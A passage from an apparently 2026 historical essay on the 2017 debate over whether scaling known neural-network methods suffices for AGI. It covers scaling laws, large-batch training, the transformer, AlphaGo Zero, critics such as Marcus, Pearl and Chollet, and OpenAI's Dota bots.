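Sun's logarithm and Baidu's power law can't both hold forever, because a score that rises logarithmically eventually passes 100%, but over a limited range they look much alike. According to *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023), later studies found power laws for both images and language. With fewer than about 25 images per category, Baidu's image networks did no better than guessing. The largest networks did somewhat worse than the curve predicted, which the team blamed on poor tuning and a shortage of GPU memory. Some runs took six weeks, far longer than the 7 to 10 days that Sutskever thought researchers could tolerate. As *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) points out, the Baidu team had shown that power laws exist without giving a way to predict how a particular network would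 perform. OpenAI's scaling laws of 2020 went further toward such predictions.

### Many chips on one network

Six-week runs are less of a problem if more chips can share the work. *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (Goyal, Dollár and colleagues, 2017), the Facebook paper that Sutskever cited in July, explains how.

Gradient descent normally uses a batch of examples at a time. The program averages the slopes over the batch and then changes the weights in a single step. To use more chips, researchers enlarge the batch and give each chip a share. Facebook gave every GPU 32 images, so 8 GPUs handled a batch of 256 and 256 GPUs handled a batch of 8,192. With the larger batch, each pass through the data has 1/32 as many steps, so Goyal and colleagues made each step 32 times larger. If the slopes hardly change over 32 small steps, one big step ends up in about the same place.

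Early in training the slopes change quickly and the shortcut fails, so the team raised the step size gradually over the first five passes through the data. With both measures, the network trained in one hour instead of 29 and mislabelled 23.74% of ImageNet's test photographs, compared with 23.60% for the 8-GPU version. Without the gradual start the error was 24.84%, and with the original small step it was 41.67%.

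The network was no more accurate than before, but Facebook could now run larger experiments. In ten days, the same 256 GPUs could do 240 times as much computation as this run required. Error rose when batches went much above 8,192 images, which limited how many chips could be added this way, but researchers soon raised that limit. In November, *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD* (Akiba and Suzuki, 2017) reported training the same network in 15 minutes on 1,024 GPUs, using a batch four times as large and reaching 74.9% accuracy, compared with Facebook's 76.3%.

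### Programs that design networks

The Google design search that Sutskever cited in July was probably, judging by the date, the one described in *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (Real, Moore and colleagues, 2017). The search started with 1,000 very simple networks. A computer repeatedly picked two at random, deleted the less accurate one, copied the other with a random change, and trained the copy. The best network it produced correctly sorted 94.6% of the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, while the best network designed by people scored 96.7%. The search took about 4 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations.

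Researchers had also invented the networks' components. The permitted changes included inserting a convolution and adding a connection that skips layers, and Real and colleagues chose them to resemble changes a human designer would try.

An earlier Google project, described in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016), did better. It had one network write descriptions of other networks and rewarded it for their accuracy after training. This produced an image classifier with 3.65% error on CIFAR-10, 0.09 percentage points lower than the best comparable human design, and a new recurrent unit that predicted text better than the widely used LSTM. The project used 800 GPUs for three to four weeks according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), or for two weeks according to a 2023 survey with the same main title.

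It is unclear how much of this success came from learning how to search. In a follow-up, *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (July 2017), Google researchers used reinforcement learning and random choice to assemble designs from parts that people had already invented. At equal compute, reinforcement learning did better by only a little over one percentage point.

### The transformer

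The year's most important new design was the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. They built it for translation, mainly for speed. Recurrent networks read a sentence in order, so the calculation for the 25th word has to wait for the first 24, and adding chips doesn't shorten that wait.

The transformer relies instead on an operation called attention. It represents each word as a list of numbers, and from each list it calculates three more, using weights learned in training. The *query* describes what sort of word would be relevant, the *key* describes the word itself for matching against queries, and the *value* holds the information to pass on. Multiplying one word's query by another word's key, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives a score for how relevant the second word is to the first. In matrix form, with Q,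 K and V holding all the queries, keys and values:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of each key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing so large that the slopes vanish and training stalls. Softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1.

In "the dog buried its bone", the scores for the word "its" might be 4 for "dog", 1 for "buried" and 2 for "bone", ignoring the other words. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to each score and divides by the total, which gives 84%, 4% and 11%. The new list of numbers for "its" is then mostly the value of "dog", so the next layer can use the information about whose bone it is. The transformer does this for every word at once, several times in parallel with different weights, and repeats it over six layers. Because attention ignores word order, the transformer also adds a pattern of numbers that marks each position.

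These calculations can run at the same time, and nearly all are matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very quickly. During training the program has the correct translation, so it can practise predicting every word at once, as long as it hides the later words from each prediction. When it translates a new sentence, it still has to write one word after another. Information also gets from any word to any other in one step, regardless of distance. But the amount of calculation grows with the square of the sentence's length. If each word is represented by 512 numbers, attention needs about a twentieth as much calculation as a recurrent layer for a 25-word sentence, but more than a recurrent layer for sentences longer than 512 words.

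On a standard English-to-German test, the large version of the transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The best earlier result was 26.36, from several networks combined, and took over three times the compute. On a practice set, a transformer with about three times the weights of a smaller one and longer training scored 26.4, compared with 25.8 for the smaller one. Increasing only the number of layers, from six to eight, slightly lowered the score.

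The transformer made the thesis more practical, because researchers could now put far more hardware to work on text. But it fits poorly with Sutskever's view that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. The large English-to-German model took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or three and a half days on eight GPUs. Real and colleagues' evolutionary search used about 17 times as much computation and did not match human designers. Vaswani and colleagues tried many variants of their design, and the basic version trained in 12 hours. In June, Sutskever had played down using hardware this way, for many modest experiments instead of one large one.

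### Go and chess without human games

In October, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned only from playing itself. It has one network, which takes a board position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Like the first AlphaGo, it also has a hand-written search through the tree of possible continuations. At each position in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest total of

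Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is how well the move has turned out so far in the search, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the search has tried this move, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search uses that estimate to update Q for the moves that led there. After 1,600 rounds, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program plays a move, strongly favouring those it explored most.

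The search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess, so the team trained the network to predict both the search's choices and the game's winner. As the network improved, so did the search it guided, which gave the network better moves to copy.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It used 4 of Google's AI chips (TPUs), while the older version used 48. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better but lost to the self-taught program. No other result that year fitted Sutskever's hopes for self-play so well. The network's design also mattered. When the training games were kept the same, a newer type of network added over 600 points to the program's Elo rating (a measure of playing strength), and merging two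 networks into one added about 600 more.

The results give less support to the claim that neural networks *alone* are enough. After a longer, 40-day training run, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185. When the team switched off the search and played the network's top-ranked move, the rating was 3,055. A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. If the rating formula holds over a gap this large, the network without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) puts 5,185 at over 1,500 points above the best human players, which would leave the network without search some 600 points below them.

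AlphaGo Zero was still a hybrid system, combining a neural network with a search that needed an exact copy of the rules to work out where each imagined move would lead. A defender of the thesis could fairly reply that the search contains no Go strategy, and that the network without search was still about as strong as the first AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion with search. Silver and colleagues wrote that their approach applies most directly to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides can see everything. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped to extend it to "other structured problems" such as protein folding.

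In December, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method as its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero dropped the built-in knowledge that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and mirror images, because this isn't true of chess. In 100-game matches, it beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its network had replaced much of the search, though not all of it.

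### One method, many separate networks

According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. DeepMind used the same method for every game but trained a new network from random weights each time, and the chess network could not play shogi.

Vaswani and colleagues found that the transformer could also learn to analyse English grammar, scoring 91.3 where the best comparable system scored 91.7, but they had to train it again for that task. Training on Sun's 300 million images improved performance on four tasks, though all four involved images and each needed further training on labelled examples. OpenAI saw a hint of more general learning that spring, when a network trained only to predict the next character of product reviews also learned to track whether a review was favourable.

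These results make it more plausible that one family of methods can learn many skills, given data and a clear score for each. They provide much less evidence about the abilities that Sutskever listed as missing in July, such as curiosity or finding underlying causes. Halving the error on ImageNet means half as many mislabelled photographs. Nobody in 2017 had a curve for general ability, and Baidu's exponents don't show whether the next 14% reduction in word-prediction error would come from better spelling or better reasoning.

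### The laboratories' hardware

In the July email that OpenAI published, Sutskever compared a count of the laboratory's hardware with his estimates for its rivals.

| Laboratory | GPUs, July 2017 |
|---|---|
| Google Brain (Google's in-house AI group) | about 100,000 |
| Facebook's AI laboratory | 15,000 to 20,000 |
| DeepMind | 50 per researcher, plus 5,000 rented from Google Brain for AlphaGo |
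| OpenAI | 600 |

Sutskever was asking a donor for more chips, so he had a motive to overstate his rivals' computing resources. The published papers can't confirm his totals, but they make a large gap between OpenAI and its rivals plausible. AlphaZero generated its practice games on 5,000 TPUs, the same number he gave for AlphaGo, though his figure was for a different kind of chip. Zoph and Le's search alone used more GPUs than OpenAI owned. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on the language model GPT-3, quotes OpenAI's later estimate that training AlphaGo Zero took 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. That is some 7,000 times as many as the transformer's English-to-German training run used, and about half as many as GPT-3 needed in 2020.

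Sutskever told Musk that Google Brain had produced impressive results over the previous year because it had 10 to 100 times more GPUs than anyone else. That advantage may explain the architecture searches, but it less easily explains the transformer, because OpenAI's 600 GPUs would have been enough to train 75 large transformers at once.

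## The objections of 2017 and 2018 and how they fared

The best record of expert opinion from these years is a survey from the summer of 2016, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. Respondents estimated how likely it was, by several dates, that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The average forecast was a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061.

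Respondents disagreed widely. Those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected such machines in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected them in 74. Seniority and number of citations made no difference. The answers also depended on the wording. Some respondents were asked when machines could take over every *occupation*, and on average they forecast a 50% chance of this within 122 years. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply can do every job, so the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. The North American group expected machines to replace surgeons in 41 years and AI researchers in 124.

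Nobody asked these researchers whether neural networks alone would be enough, so the survey is only indirect evidence about the 2017 thesis. Still, the average respondent did not rule out rapid progress. Researchers may have been more sceptical in conversation than in their survey answers. *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018), a sceptical blog post, reports an impression that most researchers confidently dismissed the idea of AGI within ten years. The post gives it a chance of at most 1–2%, arguing that nothing comparable to AlphaGo had appeared in over two years. Its example of a real breakthrough is a program that plays many games well after training on one.

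Most critics who published their reasons expected neural networks to stay at the centre of AI and doubted only the strict form of the thesis, that known methods would be enough. Sutskever also doubted the strict form, and the gaps he listed for Musk in July 2017 (transfer, underlying causes, unfamiliar settings) were similar to those the critics named. A smaller group, led by the psychologist Gary Marcus, rejected the broad form as well.

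### Learning from a few examples

In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, a network that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen's pixels and the score. It did badly at Frostbite, in which the player hops across moving ice floes to collect the pieces of an igloo. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, a 2016 paper by Lake, Ullman and two other cognitive scientists, compared DQN's progress on the game with that of a professional games tester who had practised for about two hours.

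| Program | Hours of play | Share of the professional's score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 924 | under 10% |
| Improved version | 2 | under 3.5% |
| Improved version | 116 | 19% |
| Improved version | 231 | 46% |
| Improved version, best score | full training | 83% |
| Second improved version, best score | full training | 96% |

Random button-pressing earns about 1.5%. Two of the four scientists then tried the game. After watching an expert on YouTube for two minutes and practicing for at most 20 minutes, they scored 7,810 and 6,710 points, compared with the professional's average of 4,335. These were single games by two motivated players, but the gap in practice time is so large that a better experiment would hardly change the conclusion.

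Lake and colleagues thought that people learn fast because they begin with some grasp of how objects and other agents behave, and use it to build a model of what causes what in the game. Someone with such a model can also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by just a little, while DQN would need retraining for each. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, made the same complaint about words, since networks of the time had no way to learn from a definition. A person who is told that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 knows immediately whether she has one.

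A reviewer of the Frostbite paper reasonably objected that the person and the program were not doing the same task, since the person had years of experience with objects, games and goals, while DQN started with random weights. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this restated their own point. They left open whether the missing knowledge had to be built in or could come from earlier learning, so their objection is compatible with the broad form of the thesis. Anyone could test it by counting hours of play and points scored.

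Pre-training has since achieved much of what the reviewer's reply suggests. A language model trained on a vast amount of text can use a new word correctly after one definition, and it can be given a new goal in a sentence. Atari programs also improved. In 2021, a program called EfficientZero exceeded the typical human score across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each, although Frostbite remained one of its weak games. The objection now applies to pre-training itself, which uses far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime, and researchers still disagree about how much that matters.

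### Recombining familiar words

Someone who learns the verb "dax" can immediately understand "dax twice". Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested whether networks can do this with an artificial language they called SCAN. It has 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, and the network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. For example:

jump opposite left and walk thrice → LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

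"Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, and "thrice" means doing the preceding action three times. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of the recurrent networks then standard in translation, training each five times. They varied which commands they held out for testing.

| Commands kept back for the test | Best score |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| Longer combinations containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
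| Those needing more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| Longer combinations containing "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last of these tests, the network trained many times on "jump" by itself, and on "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination. It still could not answer "jump twice" correctly. "Turn left" was easier because the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so it had appeared in many contexts during training, while JUMP had appeared only alone.

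A few examples helped, but not as they would help a person. With 8 different combinations of "jump" in the training set the score was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. Even networks with good scores made some strange errors. One could follow "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". It had apparently learned a large number of overlapping patterns rather than the rule.

Other researchers questioned how much could be concluded from this. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that success or failure on SCAN does not necessarily measure strong generalization. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), by Baroni, Lake and a colleague, introduced tests using only words the networks had already seen in combination with others, and found considerable generalization but still no consistent use of rules. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) found that convolutional networks did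 better than recurrent ones, but that their errors were also unsystematic. A network with separate parts for syntax and semantics (2019) also improved the scores, but part of the solution was built into its design.

The large change came from language models. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports a test of a version of GPT-3 on the long commands, without training on SCAN's roughly 17,000 examples. The prompt contained 8 examples of breaking a command into shorter ones and 14 of translating short commands into actions. For "look around right thrice and walk twice", which needs 26 actions, the model first lists "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice", then translates them in that order with its earlier answers in view. Its accuracy was 99.7%. With an ordinary prompt, the same model's accuracy was only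 16.7%, according to *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024).

Both sides can cite this result. The model's low score with the ordinary prompt makes it unlikely that it had simply memorised SCAN from the internet, and the researchers added no symbolic machinery to the network. But they supplied the method of decomposition, and SCAN's grammar has only 20 rules (*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, 2022), so 22 well-chosen examples come close to listing them.

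Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in *Nature* in 2023. They trained an ordinary transformer on a long series of small tasks, each with its own word meanings, so that memorising any one meaning was useless. They had suggested this kind of training in their first paper. The transformer made almost no errors on the "jump" test, but it still failed on sequences longer than those it had practised. A known network design could therefore learn to recombine words when trained on tasks that required it, which counts against the strict form as of 2017 and in favour of the broad form.

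### Cause and effect

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who had won the Turing Award for his work on probability and causation, based his objection on mathematics. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he sorted questions into three levels. The lowest is association, or what seeing X tells us about Y. The next is intervention, or what happens to Y if we make X happen. The highest is the counterfactual, or whether Y would have happened if X had been different. Data from a lower level are not enough by themselves to answer a question from a higher one.

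An invented example shows why. Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients, half of whom took a drug.

| Blood pressure | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| High | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All patients | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

If doctors gave the drug mostly to people who already had high blood pressure, the fair comparison weights the two groups equally, since each has 100 patients. Pearl's formula for this case is

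P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z), summed over the values of z

Here x is taking the drug, y is recovery, z is blood pressure, and "do" marks an intervention. If everyone were given the drug, 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% would recover, compared with 60% if nobody were, so the drug works. But suppose instead that the doctors chose patients at random and the drug raises blood pressure. Then the bottom row is the right comparison, and the drug does harm. The table is the same in both cases, so even a million more patients in the same proportions would not show which case is true.

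Pearl concluded that deep learning, however impressive, was stuck at the first level, and that machines would need a causal model to reach human-level intelligence. The theorem is sound, but it is about data, so it applies equally to a symbolic program that only observes. It also leaves two ways to get past the first level. An agent that acts can run experiments, as Pearl acknowledged when he described children learning the effects of their actions through play. A network trained on text can learn from accounts of experiments people have already run, such as medical articles, which usually state whether the patients were chosen at random.

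Pearl accepted the second point in a 2023 interview with *Amstat News*, a statisticians' magazine. He said his theory had assumed observations of the world, whereas language models train on text that describes causes. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) had already taken up his concern from within the field, arguing that finding the separate factors behind a set of data is itself a causal question.

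Tests of his claim about what machines could not do have had mixed results. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of quantities, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which causes which. It was right 97% of the time, better than any earlier method, although the team found signs that it had memorised parts of the test. The same year, Zhijing Jin and colleagues replaced real quantities with letters, so that memorised facts could not help, and asked 17 language models which causal conclusions followed from a list of correlations. The models did little better than chance. Language models had evidently absorbed much of what people know about causes, but they could not reliably work out new causal relations from correlations alone. Models have improved greatly since, so the second result is a poor guide to what they can do in 2026.

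### Doubts among neural-network researchers

Geoffrey Hinton, Sutskever's former teacher, had spent three decades promoting backpropagation. At a conference in September 2017, he told the news site Axios that he was now "deeply suspicious" of it. "My view is throw it all away and start again," he said (quoted in Slashdot, *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over*, 2017). He thought the field would probably have to invent entirely new methods. Other scientists at the conference disagreed. Two weeks later, MIT Technology Review (2017) made a similar argument to Hinton's, observing that nearly every recent advance depended on a breakthrough from the 1980s.

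Hinton was not giving up on neural networks. Marcus traced Hinton's worry to the need for labelled data, and Hinton had also complained that convolutional networks might need exponentially more examples to recognise objects from new angles. The need for labels turned out to be the easier problem to solve, since language models learn from unlabelled text. Hinton was half right about the problem, but these models still use backpropagation, so the replacement he expected was unnecessary. By May 2023, when he left Google, he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). In June 2026 he was warning that machines would soon be much smarter than people (Lichtenberg, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*).

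Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook and had developed convolutional networks, thought AI still lacked a model of the world. A baby learns, mostly by watching, that unsupported objects fall. LeCun wanted machines to learn the same way, by predicting what happens next in a video, which needs no labels. In November 2018 he wrote that something was obviously missing, since deep learning existed and AGI did not, but that deep learning would be part of the solution (The Next Web, 2018).

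LeCun's position rejects the strict form of the thesis but supports something close to the broad one. Until AGI arrives, no experiment can refute the claim that something is missing. The proposal about prediction was easier to test, and it succeeded sooner with text than with video. LeCun does not think predicting text is sufficient, and he left Meta in late 2025 to work on world models.

Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, and three colleagues argued in the journal *Neuron* in July 2017 that neuroscience could suggest new algorithms and help researchers judge whether existing ones were on the right track. One of their examples was DQN, which stores past moments of play and trains on them again, much as the hippocampus appears to replay experiences during rest. They listed intuitive physics, efficient learning, transfer and planning by imagination as areas in which machines still fell short.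 Lake, Sutskever or Pearl could have agreed with most of that list. But the largest advance of that summer, the transformer, came from engineers who wanted faster translation, and it owed little to recent brain research.

### Marcus, LeCun and innate structure

Marcus's case against the broad form of the thesis began with a small experiment from 1997. He trained networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks copied new even numbers correctly, but when given 15 they returned 14.

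This follows from how gradient descent adjusts weights. In binary, 15 is 1111 and 14 is 1110. Every even number ends in 0, so the last input was always 0 during training. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weights from that input never changed. The correct last output was also always 0, so the network learned to give 0 there whatever the other digits were. It was learning a separate rule for each digit, where a person would see the single rule "copy the input". Marcus found that adding units and layers did not help.

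Twenty years later, Marcus argued in *Deep Learning* that networks were still failing outside the range of their training. A successor of DQN played the game Breakout well but failed when researchers moved the paddle slightly. The average score of sixteen programs that answered questions about a passage of text fell from 75% to 36% when researchers inserted one distracting sentence. Marcus wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among several and combine it with symbolic systems, which easily handle rules such as "copy the input". He conceded that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for anything besides deep learning.

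He debated LeCun at New York University on 5 October 2017, with the philosopher David Chalmers as moderator, on the question *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?* In Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, his account of the dispute, he wrote it as a formula:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

The letters stand for innate algorithms, innate ways of representing things, innate knowledge, and experience. Marcus proposed ten elements to build in, including representations of objects, causality, operations on variables, and translational invariance (the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves). Chalmers pressed LeCun on the list, and LeCun answered that none of the ten needed to be innate.

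Marcus replied that AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented as learning from a blank slate, had its tree search and the rules of each game built in. He also pointed out that LeCun's own convolutional networks build in translational invariance, which LeCun had defended in 1989 by arguing that networks generalise better with more built-in knowledge. Marcus admitted that his positive case was weaker, because nobody had systematically tested which innate elements help across many tasks.

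In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested one element, built-in translational invariance. They cut photographs into small squares and fed them to a transformer as if they were words, without the convolutions that build in this invariance. The transformer did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet's million or so images, but better than them when first trained on the 300 million images that Sun and colleagues had used in 2017. Innate structure substituted for data, helping when data were scarce and becoming a slight handicap when they were plentiful. The result supports LeCun's answer for this one element, though Marcus's concession about infinite data would also lead one to expect it. Innate structure could still be useful where data are scarce, as they often are for robots and scientists.

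Several of Marcus's examples no longer hold. He wrote that deep learning had little to offer on questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, or how to free a rope from a bicycle's spokes. Chatbots now answer both. Language models also copy invented words and random strings they have never seen, because their training text includes examples of so many different things being copied. His general claim, that deep learning *must* be supplemented, is much harder to test. One working system without symbolic parts would refute it, but nobody can say how long to wait for one, and he could count any system that runs a calculator or a search as a hybrid.

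Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI* that Marcus still considers the problem structural and that Richard Sutton has praised his arguments about the limits of language models. Brockman, who expected AGI within a couple of years, conceded in an interview that models still struggle with some very basic tasks.

### Chollet's prediction about programming

François Chollet, a Google engineer and the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, made the riskiest prediction of the group. In *The limitations of deep learning*, a May 2017 post on the Keras Blog, he wrote that even with hundreds of thousands or millions of product descriptions, each paired with the source code engineers had written for it, nobody could train a deep learning model to read a description and produce the code. He said programming, scientific reasoning and long-term planning were out of reach for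 such models "no matter how much data you throw at them".

Chollet's argument was that each layer of a network bends and stretches its input smoothly, so the whole network is one smooth transformation from inputs to outputs. Such a transformation can fill the gaps between training examples if they lie close together, which he called local generalization. People, he argued, are capable of "extreme generalization" to situations unlike any they have met. In his example, engineers can use physics to land a rocket on the moon within a few launches, while a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches. He added that most programs cannot be expressed as a smooth transformation at all, so more layers and more data would help only superficially. His essay is therefore an objection to the broad form of the thesis as well as the strict one, at least for networks of the kind he described.

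The prediction about code was wrong. In the spring of 2026 Brockman described an OpenAI engineer who gave a model a design document and watched it write the program, add monitoring, and measure and improve the program's speed. Brockman was promoting his company's product, but programmers now commonly use models this way.

Chollet was mostly right about the geometry but wrong about what it implied. A language model applies a smooth transformation to produce each piece of text. That piece is then added to the model's input and the transformation is applied again, thousands of times if necessary, with a discrete choice at each step. A long series of these steps can carry out a procedure that no single pass could, just as the SCAN model succeeded by writing down its intermediate answers. When the model can also run its code and read the error messages, it doesn't have to get the program right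 from the description alone.

Extreme generalization is harder to assess, since a model might succeed at programming because it has seen so many programs. In 2019 Chollet published ARC, a test meant to exclude that explanation. It consists of coloured-grid puzzles, each with its own rule and only a few examples of it. General-purpose language models still scored below 10% in mid-2024. That December OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 76%, and Chollet has since made harder versions.

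## Dota and the robot hand, 2017 to 2019

In 2017 OpenAI had two large projects that tested whether more compute could make known methods work on hard problems. One was a program to play Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, and the other was a humanoid robot hand that had to learn to handle a Rubik's Cube. Both used reinforcement learning in simulation, where a program can gather experience much faster than in the real world.

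In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI would master the one-on-one version of Dota in a month. He also wrote that within six months the robot hand would do at least one of three things: solve a Rubik's Cube, spin a pen or roll a pair of Chinese balls. OpenAI took two months to master the game and more than two years to get the hand to solve the cube.

### The one-on-one bot

Brockman testified in Musk's lawsuit on 5 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026). Lopatto and Lawler (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, report that he said the researcher Jakub Pachocki trained the first Dota bot on 16 processor cores. Brockman said the team then doubled the cores every week, "and the AI got 2x better". They expected the gains to peter out, he said, "but it never did".

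A June 2017 email from Sutskever, which OpenAI later published, supports part of this account. He wrote that every Dota experiment used more than 1,000 cores, which is consistent with six doublings from 16 to 1,024, and that adding machines was still improving performance. Neither man explained how to measure "2x better", and Brockman was defending a company in which he had a very large stake.

On 11 August 2017 OpenAI's Dota bot beat Danil Ishutin, a former world champion known as Dendi, on stage at The International, the game's annual championship. That night Musk called the win "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step, and talks about a for-profit company followed.

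The duel involved only a small part of Dota. Both sides played the same character, and a player won by killing the opponent twice or destroying a tower. When OpenAI let other people at the championship play the bot, some of them found ways to beat it. One trick was to lure the bot's creeps (soldiers that the game itself controls) into chasing the player around the map while the player's own creeps wore down the bot's tower. This trick had presumably never come up in self-play. Sutskever had told Musk in July that each day of training made the bot harder to exploit, which may have been true, but amateurs could still exploit it a month later.

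### The five-player game

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the five-player program, OpenAI Five. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the program acts 7.5 times a second, so it makes about 20,000 decisions per game. A chess game takes about 80 moves and a Go game about 150. At each step, a Dota character has between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions, compared with about 35 legal moves in chess and 250 in Go. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, so it has to guess what its opponents are doing elsewhere.

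Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes. The network had about 159 million weights, most of them in an LSTM, which carries a memory from each step to the next. It received about 16,000 numbers describing positions, health and so on, rather than the picture on the screen, because drawing every frame would have required many times more computing power. OpenAI tried to include only what a human player could find out, but a person has to click around the map to see it all, while the network received it at once.

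OpenAI also simplified the game. The program could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed several items that let one player control several units. Hand-written rules controlled equipment purchases, the choice of abilities to improve, and the courier that delivers purchases. A conventional search procedure picked the heroes before a match, using the network's estimated chance of winning with each of the 4.9 million possible line-ups.

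During play, OpenAI Five's network chose moves and attacks without searching through possible futures. AlphaGo Zero needed such a search to beat the best human players, so OpenAI Five was better evidence that a network could play well without one, at least in a game that rewards quick reactions as well as planning.

### How the program trained

OpenAI Five began with random actions and learned by self-play. It played 80% of its games against its latest version and the rest against earlier versions. Playing earlier versions reduced the risk of cycling through strategies that each beat the previous one, as in rock, paper, scissors.

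OpenAI updated the weights with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had introduced in July 2017. PPO makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected and less likely if it led to less. The difference between actual and expected reward is the *advantage*, A, and a second output of the network supplies the expectation. The risk is that a few lucky games will cause a large change that ruins a good player. PPO therefore compares each action's new probability with its old one. If r is the new probability divided by the old, training tries to increase the average of

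min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where "clip" replaces any r below 0.8 with 0.8 and any r above 1.2 with 1.2. Suppose the program chose an action with a probability of 10% and it turned out well. Raising the probability to 12% increases the formula's value, but raising it further adds nothing, so the update has no reason to go beyond 12% until there are new games to learn from. For an action that turned out badly, the corresponding limit is 8%.

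Schulman and colleagues found that PPO outperformed similar methods on simulated robots and Atari games, and it was much simpler to program than its closest predecessor. OpenAI tried several other methods on Dota early on, and PPO was the first to make any progress.

Rewarding only victory would give little guidance on 20,000 decisions, so Berner and colleagues also rewarded events that good players consider useful. Winning was worth 5 points, destroying an outer tower 2.25, and each piece of gold 0.006, while a hero's death subtracted 1 point. A setting called team spirit controlled how much of their rewards the heroes shared. It started at 0.3, which meant a hero kept 70% of what it earned and the team split the rest equally. By the end of training, the heroes shared all their rewards.

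This practice, called reward shaping, builds human knowledge into training. In a small experiment that rewarded only winning, the program still learned to beat a hand-written bot consistently, but it needed far more games. OpenAI also helped the program learn to fight a powerful monster called Roshan. Early in training, Roshan killed the program so reliably that it learned to stay away for good, even after it had become strong enough to win. OpenAI randomized Roshan's health in training games so that the program sometimes met a weak Roshan early on and discovered the reward for killing it.

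### Losses in 2018 and the win over OG

OpenAI started the main training run on 30 June 2018 and tested the program against increasingly strong teams.

| Date | Opponent | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators | 2 | 1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and Chinese Legends | 0 | 2 |
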